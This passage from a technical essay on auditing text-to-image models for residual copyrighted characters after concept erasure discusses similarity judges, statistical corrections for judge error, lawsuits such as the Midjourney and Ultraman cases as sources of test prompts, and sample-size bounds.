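| SSCD | 43.7% | 58.3% | 90.0% |
| PDF-Emb (trained on D-Rep) | 79.9% | 61.7% | 81.7% |
| CopyJudge | 75.7% | 91.7% | 93.3% |
| Always answering "no" | about 73% | 50% | 50% |

CopyJudge did far better than the distance measures on characters. But on D-Rep it barely beat a judge that never reports infringement, and its scores imply that it found slightly less than half of the infringing pairs. On the other two sets, it made nine errors in 120 images, all missed copies. Liu and colleagues selected those images by hand, probably as fairly clear examples. They also chose the threshold that gave each method its best score, apparently on the test images themselves.

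The extra steps helped only a little. On 200 D-Rep pairs, GPT-4o alone was right 73.7% of the time. Adding abstraction and filtration raised this to 76.5%, and the full system reached 78.5%, with a spread of about two points between runs. The full system takes 89 seconds per pair, compared with 12 for a single call to GPT-4o. At that speed, checking 10,000 outputs would take more than ten days unless the auditor ran comparisons in parallel.

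The labels are a bigger problem, because they record resemblance rather than infringement. At least eight of the ten artworks are in the public domain, including the *Mona Lisa* and *The Birth of Venus*. A filtration step that removed public-domain material would leave nothing of these works to compare, so the correct legal answer would be "no" for every imitation of them. Yet CopyJudge gave a stylised version of one iconic artwork a score of 0.9 and judged infringement likely. The example pairs in the third step may contribute to this, because their scores also come from people judging similarity.

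Some of CopyJudge's recorded failures show the same confusion. It gave two colourful streets a similarity score of 4 out of 5 where people gave 1, which looks like a real mistake about a common scene. Another pair showed the same person in a formal portrait and in a relaxed pose with different clothes. People scored this pair 5, but CopyJudge scored it 2, citing differences in style, composition and context. Copyright in a portrait does not cover the sitter's face, so CopyJudge's score may have been closer to the law than the human score.

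### AMCR

Whole-picture similarity can also miss a small logo. Suppose a logo covers 5% of an output and scores 0.95 for similarity to the reference, while the rest of the picture scores 0.20. The average weighted by area is only 0.24. If the measure gave the logo 80% of the weight, the score would be 0.80.

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AMCR*, try to find the right region automatically. AMCR first rewrites risky prompts, for example by replacing a plumber's red cap with a neutral-coloured one. Its detector then adds noise to the reference picture and removes it again in parallel with the generation of the output, so that it can compare the two at the same stage. The generator's cross-attention shows which parts of the output respond most strongly to words in the prompt, and AMCR turns this into a mask. CLIP converts small patches of both pictures into vectors, and the detector calculates

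score = (1/β) log Σⱼ exp(β cos(g, uⱼ))

where g is the average vector of the output's patches, weighted by the mask, and uⱼ is the vector of patch j in the reference. With a large β, the score comes close to the best single match. A last step uses the score to train the generator away from the reference.

The mask highlights regions that respond to the prompt's words. When the prompt is indirect, the most telling evidence is often a feature it doesn't mention, such as Mickey's round ears, and the mask may give that feature less weight. The method also needs access to the generator's internal activity, so an outside auditor can't use it on a hosted service.

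AMCR's accuracy on D-Rep was 73.5%, again close to what a judge would score by always answering "no", although it found more of the infringing pairs than CopyJudge did. Yin and colleagues also report 59.3% accuracy on images from LAION-5B, which has captions but no similarity labels, and they don't explain where their labels came from. Two of the rival methods' results here are arithmetically impossible, because a method that is right 31% of the time cannot reach the F1 score reported for it. The LAION comparison is therefore poor evidence that AMCR works.

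### How often vision-language models are wrong

A cheaper approach is to show a vision-language model the output and ask what it contains. Researchers usually report two figures for such a judge. Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of images with the target that the judge flags. Precision is the share of flagged images that really contain the target. (F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.)

*Can Large Vision-Language Models Detect Images Copyright Infringement from GenAI?* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, on 1,000 images of Spider-Man, Batman, Iron Man, Superman and Super Mario. The researchers made the difficult images, which were lookalikes, by describing a character and putting his name in the negative prompt. Ten people who knew the characters voted on 50 ambiguous images.

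Hoag and colleagues summarise the results as recall above 0.8 and precision below 0.6. Most of the results fit this description, but precision for Mario ranged from 0.63 to 0.82. Mario also had the largest share of positive images, at 64%, which makes high precision easier to achieve. Without examples, Claude 3.5 had perfect recall on every character, and its precision was within two points of the share of positive images. A judge would get these scores by labelling almost every image positive. Some other entries are inconsistent with those shares, such as GPT-4o's precision of 0.37 on Batman with perfect recall, so the general pattern is more reliable than any single figure.

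Xu and colleagues suggest that the models focus on single features, such as Mario's moustache or Superman's cape, instead of the overall resemblance. The evidence for this is thin. They asked GPT-4o mini for a "plausible reason" why each wrongly flagged image violated the character's rights, which invites a justification and may not reveal how the model decided. The models also had to say whether an image raised copyright issues, while the human labels recorded resemblance, so some of the disagreement may come from the difference between the two questions.

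Hoag and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2026 with 14 newer open-weight models and 14,809 generated and web images. The best model, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, had an F1 score of 71.3% and an accuracy of 67.7%. Its F1 was only about 8 points higher than the 63% a judge would get by flagging every image. Together, its F1 and accuracy imply that it flagged about 86% of images with the target and 48% of those without it.

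That 48% false-alarm rate cannot apply to the main experiment in the same study, where the judge found something recognisable for only 27–28% of indirect prompts. At that rate, it would have flagged nearly half of all outputs even if none contained a target. The labels probably explain part of the discrepancy, because they record whether one named target appears, whereas the judge counted anything recognisable. If it correctly spotted Superman in a picture labelled "not Batman", that counted as a false alarm. When the judge correctly flagged an image with a single target, it gave the right name 89.6% of the time, so an auditor can avoid much of this problem by counting only answers that name the target.

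### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Precision depends on how common the target is, so it changes when an edit makes the target rarer. Sensitivity and specificity, the share of images without the target that the judge correctly passes, are more useful because they describe each kind of image separately. If the auditor knows both,

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

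This is the earlier correction for logo counts in a different form, with the false-alarm rate written as one minus the specificity. Suppose a judge flags 28% of an edited model's outputs and has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8. Then

true rate = (0.28 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.08 / 0.7 = 11.4%

Of 1,000 outputs, about 114 contain the target, and the judge flags 103 of them. It also flags 177 of the 886 that don't contain it, so nearly two thirds of its flags are wrong.

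The same judge slightly understates the rate for an unedited model. If the true rate before the edit was 90%, the judge would report 83%. The surviving share would then be 28/83, or 34%, using the raw figures, but 11.4/90, or 13%, using the true rates. Both the before and after rates therefore need correcting.

The judge's error rates are also estimates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes their uncertainty. If the auditor measured the judge's errors on 100 images with the target and 100 without, the 11.4% estimate has a 95% interval of roughly 0% to 21%. Judging 10,000 outputs instead of 1,000 would barely narrow this interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 100 labelled images without the target. Labelling 400 images without the target would narrow it to about 5–18%.

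Lee and colleagues acknowledge that using human labels alone is sometimes more precise, and it would be in this example. The table compares three ways to use 200 human labels here.

| Use of 200 human labels | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Measure the judge's errors on 100 images with the target and 100 without, then use the formula | 0–21% |
| Judge 200 random outputs without software | 7–16% |
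| Check 100 random flagged outputs and 100 random passed ones | 8–15% |

In the last design, the auditor multiplies the rate people find in each group by that group's share of the outputs, then adds the results. If the judge flags 28% of outputs, and people find the target in 37% of flagged outputs and 1.6% of passed ones, the true rate is 0.28 × 0.37 + 0.72 × 0.016, or about 11.5%. This works only when the labelled images come from the outputs under test. The formula based on the judge's error rates can use labelled images from elsewhere, but only if those rates are the same for those images and the outputs under test.

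Checking the outputs that the judge passed matters most when it reports no failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of a text-based judge, points out that without independent human labels, a reported rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate. The edited model may have stopped producing the character, or it may still draw a version that the judge always misses.

### Why the labels must come from the edited model

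An unedited generator mostly produces either a clear Mario or something quite different. An edited one may produce a plumber with half of Mario's traits, or a damaged picture that is hard to classify. A judge will probably make more mistakes on these images. In *EMMA*, the object classifier's agreement with people fell sharply on images from edited models.

Using the wrong error rates can undo the correction. Suppose the judge's specificity is 0.95 on the unedited model's outputs but 0.8 on the edited model's. An auditor who used 0.95 in the example above would get

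(0.28 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.95 − 1) = 27%

and would report more than twice the true rate of 11.4%.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a judge's errors can reverse a comparison between two text models. Two judges marked answers to biology questions from Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but both judges were much worse at marking its answers. The raw marks put it about 12 or 13 points behind, depending on the judge, and correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates put it 22 or 33 points behind. Using separate error rates for each model removed the confident wrong answer, but the resulting intervals were too wide to be useful. A method that combined human labels with the judge's marks on each model's own answers correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, although it overstated the gap.

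Fiedler's numbers shouldn't be applied to images, but comparing a model before and after erasure has the same structure. The auditor needs human labels for the original model and for each erasure method being compared. Prompts that name a character and prompts that describe one may also need separate labels, because a prompt that lists Mario's clothes will produce more near-misses than an unrelated prompt.

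### Court decisions as a test set

All of these corrections treat human labels as the truth. That is reasonable for judging whether a work or brand appears in an output, but court findings are the obvious source of truth for infringement. An ideal test set would contain hundreds of picture pairs, each with a judge's or jury's finding on substantial similarity.

The data researchers have collected falls well short of this. The 30 real pairs in *Semantic to Structure* come from alleged disputes, but the researchers chose them by people's ratings rather than court outcomes. *Dissecting Judicial Reasoning in U.S. Copyright Damage Awards* (2026) analyses rulings on how much money a defendant owes, which usually matters only once infringement is established. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI*, list the lack of standardised evaluation among the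 field's open problems.

Even a larger collection of court decisions would contain a disproportionate number of close cases. Owners rarely sue over pictures that look nothing alike, and defendants who made an obvious copy usually have good reason to settle. Suppose that 900 out of 1,000 disputes are clear and 100 are borderline, and that only the borderline ones reach judgment. A tool that is right on 95% of the clear disputes and 60% of the borderline ones is right 91.5% of the time overall, but it would score 60% on the decided cases. The bias could also favour a tool if its threshold suited close cases but not ordinary outputs. Scharrenberg and Sun say that PSALM, their judge for texts, is more reliable at the extremes than in borderline cases, so court decisions would mostly test it on the cases it judges least reliably.

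A settlement doesn't show whether an output was too similar to a protected work or brand. A company may pay to avoid legal costs or bad publicity even if it expects to win, and a rights owner may accept a small payment because a trial is risky. The terms are also often confidential. A tool trained to count every settlement as infringement would predict which disputes companies prefer to settle rather than which outputs infringe.

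The result of a case is also a poor label for similarity. A defendant can win because of fair use, a licence or independent creation, even if the works are nearly identical. In the Batmobile case, the owner won without the court applying a test of substantial similarity, and in the James Bond case, the court only predicted who would win. Of the American copyright cases described earlier, only *Steinberg* involved a comparison of two still pictures. Someone would have to read each decision and extract the finding on similarity, if there was one.

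This leaves few usable cases, and even fewer are comparable because the law differs between jurisdictions. A European court, which doesn't rely on overall impression, might decide *Steinberg* differently. Even within the Ninth Circuit, decisions from before 2020 may reflect the abolished inverse ratio rule. If 30 comparable pairs remained and a tool got 24 right, its accuracy would be 80%, with a 95% interval of about 63–90%. A vision-language model's training data also probably included text about the famous cases, so it may recall their outcomes instead of comparing the works.

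Auditors can still use decided cases as test examples. They can check whether a tool detects the skyline details that mattered in *Steinberg*, or whether it discounts the features that any two jewelled bees must share. A tool that fails these checks is unsuitable, but passing them does not establish its error rate.

### A panel of lay people and lawyers

A panel could label the audit's own outputs, including the easy cases that never reach court. The auditor would draw a random sample of images from both the edited and unedited models, check that it includes both flagged and passed images, and hide from the panel which model made each one.

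Lay members should come from the work's audience. One group would answer the open question from the Coca-Cola survey, which measures recognition. Another would see the output beside the original and judge whether the two are similar in expression, which is closer to the intrinsic test.

Copyright lawyers would judge whether the output takes enough of the listed protected traits to be too similar. They should write down their reasons and the jurisdiction they are assuming. They also need to be able to answer "unclear", because forcing a yes or no would hide the cases where the law is uncertain.

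The panel's disagreements would show how precise any automatic judge can hope to be. Suppose two lawyers each find infringement in 30% of images and agree on 80% of them. If they answered independently, they would still agree on

0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58%

so they have achieved (80 − 58) / (100 − 58), or about half, of the possible agreement beyond chance. A tool that matched one lawyer 90% of the time would then have learned that lawyer's habits as much as the law. An auditor in this position should report a range, from the images that every lawyer considered infringing to those that at least one did.

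## What lawsuits show about prompts and outputs

Court files are a good source of test prompts because they record outputs that a rights owner objected to, often with the prompts that produced them. But lawyers choose these examples to win a case, so the examples can't show how often a generator produces a protected work. The cases below show what commercial systems produce without concept erasure, sometimes with a filter in place.

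### The prompts in the Midjourney complaints

In June 2025, Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in federal court in Los Angeles. Warner Bros. Discovery filed a similar suit in September, and the judge agreed in November to combine the two, according to PacerMonitor's *Warner Bros Entertainment Inc et al v Midjourney, Inc*. The studios allege that Midjourney copied their films and programmes for training and that its outputs copy their characters.

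Disney and Universal's *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025) sets out 31 image prompts that the studios ran and eight more from a January 2024 article by the AI researcher Gary Marcus and the film artist Reid Southen. Warner Bros. Discovery's *Complaint* (2025) has 22 image examples. The table sorts all 61 into prompts that name a character, film or series, prompts that describe characters without naming them, and generic prompts that many characters could fit.

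| Who ran the prompts | Named | Descriptive | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disney and Universal | 29 | 0 | 2 |
| Marcus and Southen | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Warner Bros. Discovery | 21 | 0 | 1 |

The studios relied almost entirely on prompts with names, such as "Bart Simpson riding a skateboard". They had little reason to avoid names, since Midjourney accepted them. Three of their prompts were generic. "Pixar" allegedly produced Sulley from *Monsters, Inc.*, "Superhero fight scene" allegedly produced Spider-Man, and "classic comic book superhero battle" allegedly produced Superman, Batman and Flash.

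All five descriptive prompts come from Marcus and Southen. One was "yellow 3d cartoon character with goggles and overalls", which the studios say produced the Minions from *Despicable Me*. Another, "popular 90's animated cartoon with yellow skin", allegedly produced the Simpsons. Marcus and Southen used version 6 of Midjourney, which has since reached version 8. The complaints are therefore much better evidence about prompts that name a character than about the indirect prompts that matter most after erasure.

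Some of the descriptions also contain clues unrelated to appearance. "Protocol droid" is a *Star Wars* term, and two of the five prompts include "screencap", which means a still from a film. According to Disney and Universal, Marcus and Southen typed only "screencap" and got Spider-Man, Loki and Elsa. Fifteen of the studios' 53 examples also include "screencap", "screenshot" or a similar word. An auditor who borrows these prompts should run each one with and without these words, because using them amounts to requesting something close to an existing frame.

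### Paired images and lists of traits

Both complaints place each output beside an official picture of the character. TechRound describes a Bugs Bunny that looks almost identical to the one in *Space Jam: A New Legacy*, and a Batman that strongly resembles Christian Bale's version in *The Dark Knight*, including the armour plates. One of the Batman prompts was for a screencap from that film.

A pair like this can show that an output came very close to a particular picture, but the studios could choose the best of several outputs and then the official picture that matched it best. An auditor should choose the reference pictures before generating anything.

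The complaints also describe the characters in words. According to Disney and Universal, Minions are yellow and capsule-shaped, with one or two brown eyes, little or no hair, and no visible nose or ears. They wear black gloves, metal goggles and often denim overalls. Marcus and Southen's prompt supplied only the colour, the goggles and the overalls, so an auditor could check the output for other traits, such as the capsule shape and the gloves. The studios allege that outputs often contain details, costumes and accessories that the prompt didn't mention.

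These lists are an owner's claims, and some have too little detail to use. Warner Bros. Discovery describes Jerry, of *Tom and Jerry*, as a small brown mouse with human characteristics, which fits many cartoon mice. An auditor would need to add details from the films and then remove the generic ones. Midjourney (2025) admitted in its formal answer that Darth Vader, Yoda and the Stormtroopers have at least some of the traits the studios listed, but that does not establish which of those traits copyright protects.

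### Midjourney's defence

Midjourney denies infringement and argues that training on copyrighted pictures is fair use. It says its users direct the images, often after much experimentation. It also says it can't know whether a picture infringes unless the copyright owner complains and explains how someone is using the picture. Midjourney lists fan art, experimentation and social commentary as legitimate reasons to draw a famous character. It argues that the studios should have used its procedure for removing specific images.

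The argument about use is reasonable, because fair use depends partly on purpose, and the same picture of Darth Vader could appear in a political cartoon or on an unlicensed T-shirt. The argument about user control is weaker for very short prompts, because the user chooses only the subject and the generator supplies the rest. Disney and Universal cite a Reddit user who shared a picture of Yoda, complete with ears and robe, and its one-word prompt, "yoda".

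In July 2026, Midjourney asked the court to reject the claims of contributory infringement, which would make it liable for helping its users infringe. MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026) reports Midjourney's argument that a service is not liable merely because some users misuse it. The company relies on *Cox*, a March 2026 Supreme Court decision that limited the liability of internet providers. The studios reply that *Cox* still allows claims against a company that intentionally promotes infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*.

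That request was still pending in October 2026, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026). If the court grants Midjourney's request, the claims of direct infringement will remain. An order of 29 September requires the company to give the studios' lawyers a complete copy of the data behind versions 4 to 8 and its video model. The data could help prove copying, but the court has not yet decided whether any of the pictured outputs infringes.

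### The order of 15 June 2026

Midjourney also wanted to see every prompt the studios had tried while preparing their complaints, with every output. The studios agreed to identify only the prompts that produced the images in the complaints, and the other outputs Midjourney had generated alongside those images. On 15 June 2026, Magistrate Judge A. Joel Richlin held that the studios did not have to disclose the rest.

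Rebecca Tushnet (2026), in *Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used*, explains Richlin's reasons. US law generally protects work product, which is material a party prepares for litigation, and the unused prompts would reveal how the studios' lawyers thought about the case. Midjourney replied that the studios had given up this protection by typing the prompts into a service that makes them public by default. Richlin disagreed because investigating a claim before suing is a normal part of litigation.

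Midjourney also warned that the studios could exaggerate the number of infringing outputs or pass off their own images as users' work. Richlin considered the number of unused prompts "infinitesimal" compared with the "tens of millions of subscriber prompts" associated with the studios' works. The two sides were already finalising a protocol for sampling the subscriber prompts, so he did not think withholding the lawyers' experiments would distort any damages.

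Tushnet, a law professor at Harvard, objects that the ruling makes it harder to learn how difficult the outputs were to obtain. Many people consider that difficulty relevant to fair use, especially when a company has tried to prevent infringing outputs. She suggests that a defendant could first present evidence of its safeguards, and the owner would then have to show they didn't work. The owner might be able to do that without revealing its lawyers' experiments.

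Tushnet's objection is good, because the number of subscriber prompts doesn't show how many attempts the lawyers needed. Midjourney may still be able to find that number, since the ruling lets it search its own records for prompts that the studios submitted, which an outside researcher can't do. According to Minerva26's *Disney v. Midjourney* (2026), another magistrate judge, in the music publishers' case against Anthropic, did consider the number of prompts behind each example relevant.

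Midjourney has asked the district judge, John Kronstadt, to overturn parts of the order. According to Sizov's *Midjourney* (2026), the company argues that the studios should disclose all their prompts and outputs. The Daily Journal's *Midjourney presses studios for broader AI discovery in copyright case* reports that, at a hearing, Kronstadt questioned the limits on a different request, for documents about the studios' own AI tools.

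### Why the examples do not give a rate

Suppose that a prompt produces Batman in only 1% of images and a lawyer generates 200 of them. The chance of getting at least one Batman is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ = 87%

A lawyer needs only one picture for the complaint, so a reader can't tell whether the prompt produces Batman 90% of the time or only rarely. Midjourney normally returns four images per prompt, so the other images from the same run will show how many of the four contained the likeness, but not whether earlier runs failed.

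Even a full record of the lawyers' attempts would give a rate only for prompts that lawyers write. Pictures that users share online are closer to ordinary use, but people share the ones they like. These pictures are still a useful source of ideas for tests. *Scooby-Doo and the Case of Stolen IP* mentions a picture in the Warner complaint that shows Batman with R2-D2 on a *Star Wars* planet, a combination an auditor might not think to test.

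The sampling protocol should give a much better picture of ordinary use. Twigger writes in *Verifiable Sampling for AI Prompts and Outputs* that Richlin approved it in August 2026 in two orders, one for private images and one for public ones. For each character or group of characters, Midjourney searches its records for agreed keywords and gives the studios 385 of the matching jobs, each consisting of one request and its outputs. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about five percentage points.

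Minerva26 explains how the studios can check the selection. A program turns each job's identifier into a scrambled number, called a hash, and Midjourney must hand over the jobs with the 385 lowest hashes. It must also list the identifier and hash of every matching job so the studios can repeat the selection. Repeated prompts stay in the sample as separate jobs, which preserves some evidence of how many attempts users made.

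The parties' experts may use the sample to estimate how many prompts produced a picture of a character, and neither side may argue that the sample is unrepresentative. Both sides can still dispute whether any output infringes. Those disputes may be slow because outputs vary and the studios will probably have to argue each alleged infringement separately, as Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025) points out.

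The protocol could easily miss indirect prompts. If the keywords for Minions are mainly names, the search will not find a prompt like "yellow 3d cartoon character with goggles and overalls". In the news publishers' lawsuit against OpenAI, the company wanted to search a sample of 20 million ChatGPT logs for keywords and hand over only the matches, but the court ordered it to produce all 20 million. An unfiltered sample like this includes indirect prompts, although someone has to find them. An auditor with access to a company's records could use a keyword sample to study names and a random sample of all prompts to look for descriptions.

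### The Ultraman decisions

In February 2024, China's Guangzhou Internet Court ruled that a website with an AI drawing feature had infringed the copyright in Ultraman, a giant silver and red hero from Japanese television. The character's Chinese licensee, which brought the suit, had typed simple requests, such as one for a picture of Ultraman. The court found the resulting images substantially similar to the character.

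By then the website had blocked the word "Ultraman", but when the court entered "Tiga", the name of one version of the character, the website still generated pictures of him. The court ordered the website to improve its filtering until ordinary prompts related to Ultraman no longer produced substantially similar pictures. It also criticised the website for having no complaints procedure, no warning to users about infringement and no clear label on generated images. It awarded 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) but did not order the removal of Ultraman from the training data, because the website used a model that another company had trained.

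The Guangzhou order nearly describes an audit. It covers ordinary prompts, so a provider probably doesn't have to stop every computer-optimised attack. Its test is whether the pictures are substantially similar, not merely recognisable. The order is less clear about prompts that describe the character without naming him. "Tiga" is another name for the character, and the court did not have to decide whether a prompt that lists only his silver body and glowing eyes is "related to Ultraman". An auditor should test descriptions of the character as well as his names.

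The Hangzhou Internet Court decided a second Ultraman case later in 2024. Users of a platform had trained LoRA adapters on pictures of Ultraman and shared the adapters so that other users could generate images of him. The court held the platform liable for helping its users infringe and awarded 30,000 yuan. An appeal court upheld the decision that December. Since further training can bring back an erased character, an audit of such a platform should also test the edited model with the adapters its users share.

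### Simple prompts and an owner's own tests

In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the Munich Regional Court ruled in November 2025 on the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, had asked ChatGPT for each song's lyrics by title. The court found that the original elements of the lyrics were recognisable in the answers. It held OpenAI, rather than the user, responsible for those answers because the prompts were simple and OpenAI had trained the model on the lyrics. The judgment was still open to appeal.

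The Munich court's reasoning weakens the argument that users direct the outputs, at least when the prompt is only a title. It would apply less well to a user who pastes in half a song and asks for the rest. An auditor should therefore record how much of the protected expression each prompt supplies. The case is of little help with indirect prompts, since every request named the song.

One question in *Disney v. MiniMax* is whether outputs from a copyright owner's own tests can count as infringement. Disney, Warner Bros. and other studios sued the Chinese company MiniMax in September 2025 over its video and image generator, Hailuo AI. Disney had generated 52 test outputs. Nanonoble, one of the defendants, argues that these can't infringe because an owner can't infringe its own copyright. The studios point to pictures and videos that other users posted on Instagram, Reddit and elsewhere. The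 court had not ruled on the requests to dismiss the case by 26 April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *Disney Enterprises v MiniMax*.

If Nanonoble's argument succeeds, rights owners will need more evidence from real users, as Getty did in its case against Stability AI. An audit should separate the outputs obtained by users, by owners and by auditors, so that a court or client can decide which to rely on.

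### Turning a case file into tests

The auditor starts with one record for each disputed output. The record should include the work, the traits the owner claims, the exact prompt, who ran it, the version of the generator, the output, the point in dispute and the outcome. The table shows two examples.

| | Minions | Ultraman |
|---|---|---|
| Work | The *Despicable Me* films | The Ultraman character, including Tiga |
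| Traits | Yellow capsule shape, brown eyes, goggles, gloves | The character's overall design, which the auditor must break down |
| Prompt | "yellow 3d cartoon character with goggles and overalls" | "Tiga", with "Ultraman" blocked |
| Who ran it | Marcus and Southen, on Midjourney 6 | The court, on the website |
| Output | Alleged copy of the Minions | Substantially similar, according to the court |
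| Dispute | Fair use, and who is responsible for the picture | Whether the filter was good enough |
| Outcome | Undecided | The website must improve its filter |

The last row needs regular updating, because courts reverse decisions and parties settle. Any spreadsheet copy of the record also needs to keep allegations distinct from findings.

The auditor then writes variants of each prompt. For the Minions, these might be:

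- the name, as in "a Minion"
- the same traits in other words, as in "a lemon-coloured animated figure in dungarees and round eyewear"
- one trait changed, as in "green 3d cartoon character with goggles and overalls"
- traits that the first prompt left out, as in "a capsule-shaped creature with one brown eye and black gloves"
- the original prompt with "movie screencap" added
- a broader request, as in "sidekicks from a popular animated film"

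The auditor should run every variant on both the unedited and the edited model, and keep the failures as well as the successes. The court's decision about the original output does not apply to the new ones. Even if the prompt "Tiga" produced an infringing output on a website in Guangzhou, a different model may respond to it differently, so someone has to judge the new output separately.

Complaints are public, so a developer can block the published prompts without solving the underlying problem, much as the Guangzhou website blocked "Ultraman" but not "Tiga". The auditor should therefore keep some test prompts hidden. A developer removing the Minions has to know the target but does not need to see every prompt. Close variants should be disclosed or hidden together, because a developer who has seen "goggles and overalls" can easily guess "eyewear and dungarees". To test whether an erasure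 method works in general, the auditor can hide whole characters, in which case all four of Warner's Batman examples would go into the same group.

Suppose Minions appear in 2% of the edited model's images for prompts the developer saw and in 18% for hidden ones. If both sets of prompts produced Minions about equally often in the unedited model, the developer has probably fitted the edit to the known prompts. Once the developer has seen the hidden prompts that still produce Minions, the auditor needs new ones for the next round. New lawsuits are a good source, since a complaint filed after the edit can't have influenced it.

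## Sample sizes, controls and the claim an audit can support

Finding no Minions in the images from 30 hidden prompts about them is some evidence that the removal worked, but a model that still draws them 5% of the time would pass the same test about one time in five. A clean result is stronger evidence when the sample is large, the prompts are varied, and the auditor knows what the same prompts produce from a model trained without the character.

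### What a clean result proves

If a model produces the target with probability p and the images are independent, the chance that n images are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Images, all clean | 95% upper bound on the residual rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

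Dividing 3 by the number of images gives nearly the same answers. The 95% means that auditors who use the method on many models will get a bound at or above the true rate at least 95% of the time.

The auditor has to fix the number of images in advance, because anyone who discards failed runs and starts again will eventually get a clean one. A single Minion in 3,000 images raises the bound from 0.10% to 0.16%, and an audit with one failure needs about 4,700 images to bring it back to 0.1%. The bound must also account for Minions the judge misses. If the judge detects only 80% of them, 3,000 apparently clean images give a bound of 0.1% / 0.8, or 0.125%.

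### Many images from few prompts

Images from the same prompt tend to give the same result. If 5% of the prompts describing the Minions always produce them and the rest never do, an auditor who generates 100 images from each of 30 prompts has a 21% chance of finding no Minions in any of the 3,000 images, which is the chance that none of the 30 prompts is among the 5%. If the auditor finds none, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of prompts that produce them is therefore 9.5%, the same as for one image per prompt. One image from each of 3,000 prompts would almost never miss a problem this large.

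For less extreme cases, statisticians estimate how many independent images a sample is worth:

effective number = total images / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where m is the number of images per prompt and ρ is the correlation between images from the same prompt. With 30 prompts, 100 images each and a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 images are worth about 59. Even separate prompts may not be independent if a language model wrote them all by rephrasing one template.

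This problem affects an ambitious attempt to put a guaranteed limit on leakage. Mansi, Marzari and Leofante (2026), in *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, take the text vector for a prompt about the target, vary it in directions associated with the target, and generate images from the results. They choose the sample size with a standard inequality,

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

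where ε is the margin of error and δ the chance that the margin is too small. A margin of 1.5 percentage points with δ = 0.4% requires about 12,270 images. However, those images come from only 600 prompts, with about 20 variations of each. If the 600 prompts are the independent units, the same formula gives a margin of 6.8 points. The variations make images from one prompt less alike, so the real margin probably lies somewhere in between.

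The bound also adds the error rates of two classifiers and the share of variations that no longer seem to encode the target. For violent content in the unedited SDXL Turbo, the classifier found violence in 15.8% of images, but the bound was 73.7%. A larger sample would barely lower the bound, because the sampling margins contribute only four percentage points.

### The average prompt and the worst prompt

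The average rate can be low even when one prompt nearly always produces the character. If one prompt in 1,000 produces a Minion 90% of the time and the others never do, the average is 0.09%. That average is the right figure for estimating how many Minions a service's customers will receive, provided the prompts are a random sample of what those customers type. But a developer's promise that nobody can obtain a Minion is a claim about the worst prompt, which random sampling can't establish. If 3,000 randomly sampled prompts produce no Minion, up to 0.1% of all prompts might still produce one, or 10,000 in every 10 million.

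Auditors search for the worst prompt, so the result depends on how long they search. Mansi and colleagues attacked three versions of SD-Turbo from which developers had tried to remove sexual content. Against the ESD and UCE versions, the attacks' success rates rose from 0% with 100 attempts to 8% and 65% respectively with 10,000, and were still rising. The same paper's certified bound was lower than the success rate of at least one attack in 4 of 36 comparisons. This can happen because the bound describes an average over vectors near the target, while an attack looks for the most productive one.

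The auditor needs fresh images to measure the success rate of any prompt the search finds, as with prompts selected on the unedited model. If 1,000 prompts each have a true rate of 5% and the auditor generates ten images from each, about 12 prompts will produce the target three or more times by chance and appear to have a success rate of at least 30%.

### What a clean-room model would have drawn

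When an edited model draws a Minion from "yellow 3d cartoon character with goggles and overalls", the likeness may come from what the model learned in training or from the words of the prompt. Software companies have long faced a similar question about copying. In a clean-room project, engineers work from a description of what a product must do, without seeing the product, so any resemblance in their version is independent creation.

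Cohen (2026), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, turns this into a mathematical test with four definitions:

- Scrubbing a dataset for a work removes the work and everything that derives from it. For Pikachu, that would include fan art and photographs of toys.
- The clean-room distribution describes what a particular user would produce with a model trained on the scrubbed data.
- A user is β-blameless if, whichever protected work is scrubbed, the user's chance of producing something substantially similar to it, or to other protected works absent from the data, is at most β.
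- A training method is (κ, β)-clean if every β-blameless user has a chance of at most κ of copying any protected work with the real model.

Under this test, a user who would rarely have copied with the clean-room model should also rarely copy with the real one. Cohen thinks a β (the user's chance of copying with the clean-room model) below 1% is certainly achievable, and conjectures that a careful user could reach one in a million or even one in a billion. A user who types a detailed description of Pikachu could have a much higher β, because the description alone might be enough to produce the character. The guarantee would then not cover that user, even if the model had learned nothing about Pikachu.

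Cohen also defines the opposite of protection, which is tainted training. Training is tainted if one fixed user, given only the unprotected ideas of a work in the training data, can copy from that data more than 99% of the time, whatever the data. Such a user can't have known the works in advance, so they must have come from the model. An earlier definition of copyright protection, near access-freeness, allows tainted training. It compares a model's output for each prompt with that of a model trained without the work. Cohen constructs a model that meets this definition and still returns a training work word for word when the prompt contains only the work's ideas. Given a summary of *Oh, the Places You'll Go!*, for instance, the model could return the whole book. An edit that passes a test on names but fails one on descriptions has a similar weakness.

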